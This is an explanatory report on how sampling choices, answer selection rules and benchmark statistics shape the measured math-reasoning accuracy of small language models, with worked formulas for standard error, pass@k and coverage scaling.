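# Inference-time sampling and measured reasoning accuracy in small language models

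## Small models, math benchmarks and the ways to draw an answer

Inference-time sampling means drawing one or more answers from a trained language model. Anyone who runs a model on a math problem has to decide how many answers to draw, how long each can be, and how to choose among them. Measured accuracy depends on each of these decisions, so a benchmark score describes the model and the procedure together. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole inference system, rather than the model's weights, as the object under evaluation.

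### How a model writes an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a question and everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the rule picks a special end marker, or when the answer reaches its token cap, the largest number of tokens it may use. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

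$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

This loop never changes an earlier token. If a solution goes wrong in its second line, the model can only correct the mistake further down.

Most models now write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. This helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model solved 20.6% of grade-school problems when it wrote the steps first, and 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly. But *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) found that its models did slightly worse on harder problems when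 they generated steps first. Developers have since trained models specifically to produce long reasoning, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

The decoding rule introduces chance. In one example problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies for 16 people to share. Suppose a model has correctly reached 96 cookies and is about to write how many each person eats. The first row of the table gives invented probabilities for the next token, in percent, and the other rows show them after common adjustments.

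| Decoding rule | "6" | "8" | "4" | "12" | "96" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.4 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Temperature 2 | 34.8 | 24.6 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.8 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

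Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it usually gives the same answer on every run, although small numerical differences can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so lowering T favours the most probable token and raising it flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

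These settings interact. In the example, top-p with p = 0.8 leaves three candidates at temperature 1. If temperature 0.5 is applied first, the two leading tokens together hold more than 80% of the probability, so top-p removes "4". Hariri and colleagues therefore ask that any report of a sampling setup give the order of the operations as well as their values. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a typical combination of k = 20, p = 0.95 and temperature 0.7 for several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

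All of these rules consider only the next token, so *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them myopic. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the model spreads its probability evenly over ten endings, and after B, only one ending is possible. Greedy decoding picks A and finishes with an answer of probability 0.06, although the answer through B has probability 0.4. The greedy answer is therefore not always the most probable one overall, or the one the model would reach most often in repeated draws.

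### What counts as small

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, reserve the term for models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) covers "tiny-to-small" models from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and Theodoropoulos and colleagues include a 9-billion-parameter model among their small ones. Here, "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters, which includes most of the models in sampling experiments like those discussed here.

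*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) compares three models under 5 billion parameters because students, researchers and small teams can realistically run them without paying for a cloud service. These users can either run a small model many times or look for the hardware to run a larger one once.

### GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME

Three sets of problems recur throughout this literature. Each problem requires a short final answer, which a program checks without grading the reasoning that led to it.

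GSM8K is the easiest of these benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues had people write about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Of these, 1,319 are for testing and the rest are for training. The answers are whole numbers, so a program can usually find them with a simple text pattern. Evaluators have to choose between a strict pattern, which accepts only an answer in the prescribed form, and a flexible one, which typically takes the last number in the text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses both.

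The GSM8K answer key contains mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the three examples in their first figure appears to have one. Six people at a party drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and gets 11. A grader using that key would mark the right answer wrong.

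MATH-500 is a sample from MATH, the dataset of 12,500 competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues collected. MATH spans seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Its test set originally had 5,000 problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 of those into their training set because they needed more training material, and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for testing. Other researchers adopted the 500, which take less compute to run than the full test set.

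Answers in MATH are harder to match because they can be fractions, roots, intervals or polynomials. The reference solutions put the final answer inside a LaTeX command, \boxed{}, and the grader compares its contents with the model's after a normalisation step that, for example, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and ignores spaces and units. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) instead instructs the model to end with a fixed phrase, extracts what follows and compares the normalised strings. If they differ, it checks whether the two answers are equal as decimal numbers within a small tolerance. The extraction pattern, as printed, stops at the first full stop, so it would read 3.5 as 3. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that accuracy on MATH differs by up to 5% between evaluation frameworks with different extraction rules, which is as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a new sampling method.

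AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the hardest of the three. The MAA, which runs it, describes it as a three-hour exam of 15 questions for students who did very well in an earlier round. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a model's answer is easy to check and a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. There are two versions a year, and evaluators usually combine them into one set of 30 problems, as in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026). That study gives most models a standard prompt: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}."

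Thirty problems is very few. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and for this reason many evaluators draw several answers per question and average. A.X

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) averages the score of K2, a model from the Korean company SKT, over eight answers per question. It counts any answer that hits the length limit as wrong, so a model that reasons at length can lose points because its answer was cut off.

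### How current models score

The largest open models now solve nearly all AIME problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 97.7% for Beam, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2 on the 2026 problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, concludes that frontier models saturate the easier final-answer competitions. The platform has shifted its focus toward proofs and research-level questions.

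Even near 100%, reported scores reflect the evaluation procedure. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 26 of 30 AIME problems, or 86.7%, compared with 99.2% in another evaluation. A single pass over 30 questions cannot produce 99.2%, since 29 correct answers give 96.7% and 30 give 100%, so the higher figure must average over repeated answers. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, possibly including the set of problems.

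Scores vary much more among small models, and size alone does little to predict them. Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained heavily for math and code, scored 94.3% on AIME 2026 and consistently beat other small and mid-sized reasoning models in their tests. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model solved only 20.6% of the much easier GSM8K problems.

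This spread is the main reason to keep using these benchmarks for small models. Hariri and colleagues point out that extra computation has little effect when problems are too easy, or so hard that correct solutions almost never turn up. A useful test falls between these extremes, so the right choice depends on the model. GSM8K left the 6-billion-parameter model of 2021 plenty of room to improve, while AIME would probably have been too hard for it. For VibeThinker-3B, AIME is too easy in this sense, and so are the other two, since AIME problems are often at the highest of MATH's five difficulty levels.

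### Longer reasoning and more branches

A model can use more computation on a question in two basic ways. It can produce a single longer answer, which gives it room to check its work or try another approach, or it can generate several answers separately, here called branches, from which one is chosen. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call these sequential and parallel scaling. Ten thousand tokens can go into one long chain of reasoning or into ten chains of a thousand tokens each, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy from both. Some methods combine the two, such as searches that score unfinished solutions and extend only the promising ones.

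If a model misreads the problem at the start of a single long answer, it has to correct the misreading within that answer. Separate branches each start afresh, but a person or program then has to pick out the good one, and every branch takes up memory while the model generates it.

Working with branches takes three steps:

1. Generate N answers to the same question.
2. Select one of them, using a rule called the selector.
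3. Score the selected answer by comparing it with the answer key.

The answer key belongs only in the third step. A student with a homework problem or a company with a customer's question has no key, so a selector that consults one can be used only in an evaluation. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the success of parallel scaling into coverage (the chance that at least one branch is correct) and the quality of the selection.

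### Three meanings of "best-of-N"

Papers use "best-of-N" for procedures that differ in exactly this respect.

Most commonly, a reward model, which is a separate model trained to score answers or reasoning steps, ranks the N branches, and the procedure returns the top one. Cobbe and colleagues did this in 2021 with 100 branches per problem and called it verification. Lightman and colleagues reached 78.2% on their 500 MATH problems the same way, but with 1,860 branches per problem from a model based on GPT-4. Without the branch count, readers can infer little from that percentage about how accurate a single answer from the model would be.

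Other methods score each answer by the generating model's own confidence, for instance the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This needs no second model, but it can lower accuracy. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a larger model than those this report focuses on. The model's expected accuracy with one answer per problem was 75.56%. When they selected the answer with the highest average log-probability from the 80, accuracy fell to 65.83%.

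The remaining usage of "best-of-N" counts a question as solved if any of the N answers is correct, so the selector is in effect an oracle with access to the solution. For the same 80 answers per question, this gives 91.67%, almost 26 points above confidence selection, and "best-of-80" could refer to either number. The use of an oracle can also be less obvious. Hariri and colleagues obtained 89.17% with a scoring model that is given the reference answer, and they label it a diagnostic for that reason.

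Wang and colleagues also count majority voting as a form of best-of-N, in which an answer's score is how often the other branches agree with it. The table gives the definitions used below.

| Term | What decides the result | Other names in papers | Usable without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The highest score from a named scoring rule, such as a reward model or the model's own confidence | Reranking, verification | Yes |
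| Majority vote | The final answer that most branches reach | Self-consistency, plurality vote | Yes |
| Coverage | Whether any of the N answers matches the key | pass@N, test@N, oracle best-of-N | No |

When N = 1, coverage equals single-try accuracy, or pass@1. For larger N, coverage is an upper limit on the accuracy of any selector that returns one of the branches. How close a selector gets to that limit depends partly on how much computation it may use. This computation counts toward the inference budget, which is all the computation an evaluation allows for a question, including any used by a reward model.

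## Scoring a single answer: greedy decoding, sampling and noise

Papers measure the gain from drawing N answers relative to either the accuracy of the greedy answer or single-try accuracy under sampling, which is usually an average over several answers per question. Both baselines measure accuracy when a user gets one answer per question, but they can differ by many percentage points.

Either greedy decoding or sampling can give the higher accuracy. In the cookie problem above, sampling at temperature 1 picks the correct token, "6", half the time, and greedy decoding picks it every time. If "8" had been the most probable token, greedy decoding would have failed every time, while sampling would still have succeeded occasionally. Greedy decoding gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the comparison depends on how often choosing the most probable token at each step leads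 to the correct answer.

### Greedy and sampled accuracy in two 1.5B models

Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, asked which problems are worth training on, and they scored their models with both sampling and greedy decoding. They started from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B writes fairly short solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a distilled model, meaning it learned from a larger model's outputs, and it reasons at much greater length. The sampled scores average four answers per problem at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and the greedy scores use one answer.

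For Qwen2.5-Math, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling made little difference after training. Averaged over six math benchmarks, greedy accuracy was within 1.7 points of sampled accuracy in all 20 training set-ups, and slightly higher in 18 of them. The gap was a little larger before training, when accuracy was 22.8% with greedy decoding and 19.9% with sampling.

Before further training, the distilled model averaged 53.6% with sampling and 38.7% with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues put sampling's lead after training at 12 to 18 points, although it was 10.5 points for the models trained on the full dataset. Greedy scores also varied much more between training runs. In one set-up, the standard deviation across four runs was 9.6 points with greedy decoding and 0.7 with sampling.

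The decoding rule may not account for the whole gap. The distilled model had up to 32,768 tokens for each sampled answer but only 12,288 for each greedy one, so some greedy answers may have reached the limit before they were complete.

### Repetition loops

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to answers that repeat the same passage over and over. Once a passage has appeared a few times, the most probable next token is often the one that continues the repetition. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the repetition usually continues until the answer reaches the token cap.

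In Qwen2.5-Math, removing the question from the prompt changed a token's log-probability by about 0.1 on average before the model started repeating itself in a loop, and by about 0.001 inside the loop. By then the model was predicting each token from the repeated text, and the question had almost no influence.

With sampling, the model can leave a loop at any token. Suppose a loop is 50 tokens long and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 98%, with the other 2% on a single alternative. At temperature 1, the chance of repeating the whole loop is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. Temperature 0.6 raises the probability of each repeated token to about 99.8%, and the chance of repeating the whole loop to about 93%. At that rate, the model still has a better than even chance of leaving the loop within ten cycles. A different token doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the model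 may fall back into the same loop.

Loops alone don't explain why only one of the two models lost accuracy. Before training, 21.3% of Qwen2.5-Math's greedy answers and 22.5% of the distilled model's ended in a word-for-word loop. One plausible reason for the difference is that Qwen2.5-Math, which solved only about a fifth of the benchmark problems before training, mostly looped on problems it would have failed anyway.

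In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that looping is common at low temperature across open reasoning models. Larger models tend to loop less, and distilled models loop a lot even when the models they learned from rarely do. Pipis and colleagues trace this to errors in learning. In an artificial task on graphs, transformers (the type of network behind these models) tended to repeat the same errors, so they kept choosing the same few actions. Pipis and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced looping but left answers much longer than necessary, and they call it a stopgap.

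More recent models have the same problem. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on two sets of hard math problems with 32,000 tokens per answer. On the set that combined recent AIME problems with the hardest problems in MATH-500, four small models scored 42.1% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with top-p sampling at temperature 0.6. On the other set, six models, including some larger ones, scored 30.6% and 42.4%. Between 50% and 61% of the greedy answers ended in loops.

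In Roush and colleagues' tables, top-p sampling at temperature 1.3 fell to 39.2% and 27.4% on the two sets, below greedy decoding on both. This contradicts their claim that greedy decoding is the worst option on both sets. Some randomness helps these models escape loops, but too much introduces tokens that disrupt the reasoning.

If a long-reasoning model loops under greedy decoding, a best-of-N method can beat the greedy score by a wide margin just because it samples. The fair baseline for any method that uses extra sampling is the average accuracy of one sampled answer at the same settings.

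### Picking one of many answers at random

Picking one of N sampled answers at random is a useful control. If a model solves a question with probability θ on each draw, the random pick is also correct with probability θ, whatever N is. Drawing more answers therefore improves accuracy only if the selection method does better than a random pick.

Yin, Cheng and colleagues included this control in *LEDOM* (2025) when they tested a new scoring rule on three math models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

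| Model | Answer used | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Greedy | 81.8 | 42.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Random pick from N | 81.1 | 40.7 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| QwenMath-7B | Greedy | 95.6 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 |
| QwenMath-7B | Random pick from N | 94.7 | 73.9 | 48.3 | 11.3 |
| OpenMath2-8B | Greedy | 89.8 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenMath2-8B | Random pick from N | 87.1 | 56.2 | 24.8 | 10.0 |

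The random pick was worse than the greedy answer in ten of the twelve comparisons, equal in one and better in one. The paper gives N as 64 in one place and 4 in another, but N does not affect the expected accuracy of a random pick.

The choice of baseline has the opposite effect here from the one it had with the looping models. On AMC 2023, a set of problems from another American competition, Yin and colleagues' scoring rule brought OpenMath2 to 40.0%. That is 15 points above a random pick, so the rule clearly found better answers among the samples. But it is no better than the single greedy answer, which takes far less compute. In a small-model test described later, greedy decoding even beats best-of-N. When a paper reports both baselines, readers can tell how well the selector works and, separately, how much it helps a user.

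### The error from a limited number of questions

Any benchmark score also contains chance. Suppose the M questions in a benchmark are a random sample from a large population of similar questions, and a model with true accuracy p on that population answers each once. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and p, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

At 30% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points for the 500 questions of MATH-500, 1.3 for the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and 8.4 for 30 AIME questions. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, so a score of 30% on MATH-500 is compatible with a true accuracy from 26% to 34%. On AIME, the interval runs from about 13% to 47%.

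Greedy decoding usually returns the same score on repeated runs, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out that a standard deviation of exactly zero across deterministic repeats doesn't measure how precise the score is.

### Why more answers per question stop helping

Answers to the same question tend to be right together if the question is easy and wrong together if it is hard, so 64 answers to each of 30 questions are not 1,920 independent results. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compare this to a survey that interviews several people from the same household, and apply the standard correction from survey statistics.

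Take n answers to a randomly chosen question and record each as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each result has variance p(1−p). If r is the correlation between two answers to the same question, every pair has covariance r·p(1−p). The variance of the sum has n variance terms and n(n−1) covariance terms, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

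The effective number of samples, n_eff, is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision as the n sampled answers. As n grows, n_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.5, a million answers to one question give less precision than two independent answers would.

Bay and Yearick estimated r from logs with 10,000 answers per problem. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 0.47 on GSM8K and 0.48 on MATH, and for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it was about 0.40 on MATH-500. Nearly all of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between questions. When they compared five sampling sessions on the same problems, the remaining correlation within a problem was about 0.0007.

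Anyone with a log of repeated answers can make the same estimate. If question i has observed accuracy p_i over n answers, and the average over all M questions is p̄, then

$$B=\frac{n}{M-1}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2,\qquad W=\frac{n}{M(n-1)}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i),\qquad \hat r=\frac{B-W}{B+(n-1)W}$$

B measures variation between questions, and W measures variation between answers to the same question. Bay and Yearick warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when a model solves most questions either every time or never, and they set negative values to zero.

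For a benchmark of M questions, the squared standard error splits into two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{M}\left[\,r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

The r inside the brackets comes from the choice of questions, and more answers don't reduce it. The other term comes from the randomness of sampling and shrinks as n grows. If a claim concerns only the questions in the benchmark, the r term drops out. The table shows the results for 30 AIME questions with p = 0.3 and r = 0.5.

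| Answers per question | Effective number | Error for a wider population of questions | Error for these 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 4 | 1.60 | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 64 | 1.97 | 6.0 points | 0.7 points |
| No limit | 2.00 | 5.9 points | 0 points |

Going from 1 to 64 answers per question removes less than a third of the error in estimating accuracy on the wider population of questions. Sixty questions with one answer each would have an error of 5.9 points, and 30 questions would need unlimited answers to match that. Bay and Yearick therefore advise evaluators to add questions once they have about 1/r answers to each. This limit on accuracy estimates is separate from the ceiling on majority voting.

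### Which error matters

The last column applies to claims such as "model A scores higher than model B on AIME 2024". With one answer per question and the numbers above, the difference between two equally good models has a standard error of 8.4 points, so a five-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. With 64 answers per question, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and a five-point lead is very unlikely to come from sampling noise.

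The claim that model A is better at competition math is broader, so the choice of questions again adds error. Giving both models the same questions cancels some of this error, because a hard set lowers both scores. Some remains, because one model may happen to be good at the topics that came up that year. The formula also understates the error for AIME, whose questions are not a random sample. It fits MATH-500 better, because Lightman and colleagues chose those 500 problems at random from a larger set.

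The difference between these claims also explains why advice on repeated runs seems to conflict. Bay and Yearick consider about two answers per question enough for estimating accuracy on a wider population of questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, which makes sense for comparing models on a fixed set.

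Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each with different random seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. On AIME, 15 points can't be a standard deviation if the answers are independent, because the maximum for 30 questions is 9.1 points. It is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. A 15-point gap among 20 runs would imply a standard deviation of about 4 points, close to what the formula predicts.

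The practical conclusion still holds after this correction. In a re-evaluation of several models that other groups had built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, the apparent improvements on AIME 2024 fell within the original model's random variation in score. The published evaluations had also used very different procedures. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per question at temperature 0.6, while Oat-Zero-7B was evaluated on one greedy answer per question, capped at 3,000 tokens.

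Other measurements agree well with the formula. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points for averages over 16, 32 and 64 runs, compared with 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7 in the worked example. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) ran an evaluation 16 times with eight answers per question, and found standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points on AIME 2024 across single-try accuracy and coverage. The formula gives 2.1 points for single-try accuracy.

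Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and they recommend using the best temperature for each model. But if an evaluator tries eleven temperatures on the same 30 questions and keeps the highest score, part of that score is luck. With ten runs at each temperature and the numbers from the example, the highest score would overstate accuracy by about 3 points even if temperature had no effect. Choosing the temperature on a separate set of questions avoids this bias.

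Claims about a training method also require repeating the training itself. *Projected Distillation* ran the same method three times with different random seeds, and the resulting models scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Repeated evaluations of any one trained model typically varied by only about 0.6 points on the larger benchmarks. Sampling more answers from the first model would have measured its score more precisely, but it would not have shown that another training run could score more than 40 points lower.

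## The chance that at least one of N answers is right

Coverage rises with N because a question counts as solved if any of its N answers matches the key. How fast it rises depends on how a model's correct answers are spread across the questions, so two models with the same single-try accuracy can have very different coverage.

### From one question to a benchmark

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each draw. One draw fails with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

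$$\text{coverage}(N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.1, coverage is 10% for one answer, 41% for five and 88% for 20. With p = 0.01, it takes 100 answers to reach 63%.

The value of p depends on the procedure as well as the model. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AIME 2026. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, most answers were cut off before they finished and counted as wrong. Raising the cap to 65,536 tokens increased coverage with 64 answers from 40.0% to 96.7%.

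For a benchmark of M questions, coverage is the average over questions:

$$\text{coverage}(N) = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_i)^N$$

Bay and Yearick prove that putting the benchmark's single-try accuracy into the one-question formula, instead of averaging the formula over the questions, overstates coverage whenever p differs between questions and N is at least 2. The function (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so its average over the questions is larger than its value at the average p. Extra draws add almost nothing on a question that the model nearly always solves, and nothing on an impossible question.

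The table shows three imaginary benchmarks on which a model has the same single-try accuracy. In the last column, p follows a Beta distribution (explained below) and is close to zero for many questions.

| Answers per question | Every p = 0.1 | Half p = 0.2, half p = 0 | Beta distribution, mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 33.6% | 32.2% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
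| 100 | >99.9% | 50.0% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 50.0% | 93.5% |

In the middle column, coverage can never exceed 50%, because the model has no chance of answering half of the questions correctly. The ranking of the last two columns reverses between 5 and 20 answers, so which one has higher coverage depends on N.

### Estimating coverage from a log of answers

An evaluator doesn't know p. What they have is a log of n answers to a question, c of them correct. The standard estimator of coverage for k answers, which comes from work on code generation, is

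$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers from the log that contain no correct answer. For n = 20, c = 2 and k = 5, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 0.553 = 0.447. Each group is a fair set of k draws, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true coverage over many repetitions. The estimator requires n to be at least k.

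Putting the observed rate c/n = 0.1 into the one-question formula gives 0.410 instead. This shortcut is too low on average, again because of convexity. The error is easiest to see when k = n. If one of 20 answers is correct, the full set of 20 contains a success, but the shortcut gives a probability of only 0.64.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compare its variance at the two extremes of k. For k = 1, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. For k = n, the estimate for a question can only be 0 or 1, and its variance is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^{2n}. With 30 questions, each with p = 0.1 and 20 answers, the sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points for single-try accuracy and 6 points for coverage at N = 20. A reliable estimate of coverage at 20 therefore needs considerably more than 20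 answers per question.

### *Large Language Monkeys*

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 formal proof problems in Lean, and a set of competitive programming problems. They made up to 250 attempts per problem at fixing real bugs in software projects. The models included Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma (2 and 7 billion) and eight Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion), most of which they tested only on MATH and the programming problems.

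Coverage kept rising in almost every case. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000, leaving two of the 128 problems unsolved. Pythia-160M, which had an accuracy of 0.27% on a single try, reached 57%. The Pythia models were the exception on competitive programming, where they solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve describes most of these results:

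$$\text{coverage}(N) \approx \exp(aN^{b})$$

Both a and b are negative, so as the number of samples grows, the exponent approaches zero and coverage approaches 100%. The paper describes the fit as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and some curves, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on the Lean problems, don't follow it closely.

This growth is far slower than the one-question formula would give. Bay and Yearick calculate from the same logs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a single-try accuracy of 27% on MATH. If every problem had p = 0.27, 20 answers would give 99.8% coverage, but the model reached only 82.9% with 100 answers.

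### Why a spread of difficulty produces a power law

On any one question, the chance that all N answers fail shrinks exponentially with N, since each further draw multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted the 128 MATH problems separately for the Pythia models and found this exponential decline on each one. But the average over problems followed a power law, with the share of unsolved questions shrinking like N^(−b) for a constant b.

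The hardest questions determine how coverage grows with N. If p is the chance that a single draw answers a question correctly, then after N draws a model has probably solved most questions with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of questions with p below 1/N. As N grows, coverage rises only as fast as 1/N falls below the p of further questions.

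The Beta distribution makes this exact. It is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β). Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so the share of questions with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). Averaging (1 − p)^N over the whole distribution gives

$$1-\text{coverage}(N)=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

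where B is the beta function, Γ is the gamma function (which extends the factorial to fractions), and the approximation holds for large N. The last column of the table above uses α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, so the unsolved share is about 2.06/√N. Halving it takes four times as many answers: it is 42% at N = 20, 22% at 80 and 11% at 320. In general, each halving multiplies the number of answers by 2^(1/α), so the climb is slowest when α is small and many questions are very hard.

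This agrees with the curve Brown and colleagues fitted. When coverage is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the unsolved share, so both shrink as the same power of N.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that coverage follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) also derives a power law, starting from a model of memorisation.

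A real benchmark can't follow a power law forever, because it has a finite number of questions. Eventually, only a few very hard questions and any impossible ones remain unsolved. The chance that a very hard question stays unsolved falls exponentially with more attempts, while impossible questions limit the highest score a model can reach. Schaeffer and colleagues show what happens without a tail of very hard items, using data on attempts to break models' safety training. Every harmful prompt worked on Llama 3 8B within the allowed number of attempts, and the attack success curve rose faster than any power law.

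### Predicting coverage from few answers

Drawing 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict coverage at large N from small samples. The simplest method plots coverage against N on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why this fails. The points on the plot all come from the same answers, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only at large N.

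Llama-3-8B-Instruct illustrates that last problem. Fitting Brown and colleagues' formula to its results at 100 and 10,000 answers would give a single-try accuracy of 11%, but the measured value is 27%. A line fitted to small N can just as easily overestimate coverage when extended to larger N. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, such lines often predicted coverage above 100%.

Their alternative is to estimate the spread of difficulty itself. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution and choose the α and β that make the observed counts of right answers most probable:

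$$\Pr(c_i \text{ correct of } n_i)=\binom{n_i}{c_i}\frac{B(c_i+\alpha,\;n_i-c_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The fitted distribution then gives coverage at any N. Each new sample goes to the question with the fewest correct answers so far, or to the one with the fewest attempts if there is a tie. Questions that the model solves easily have almost no influence on coverage at large N, so there is little reason to measure them precisely.

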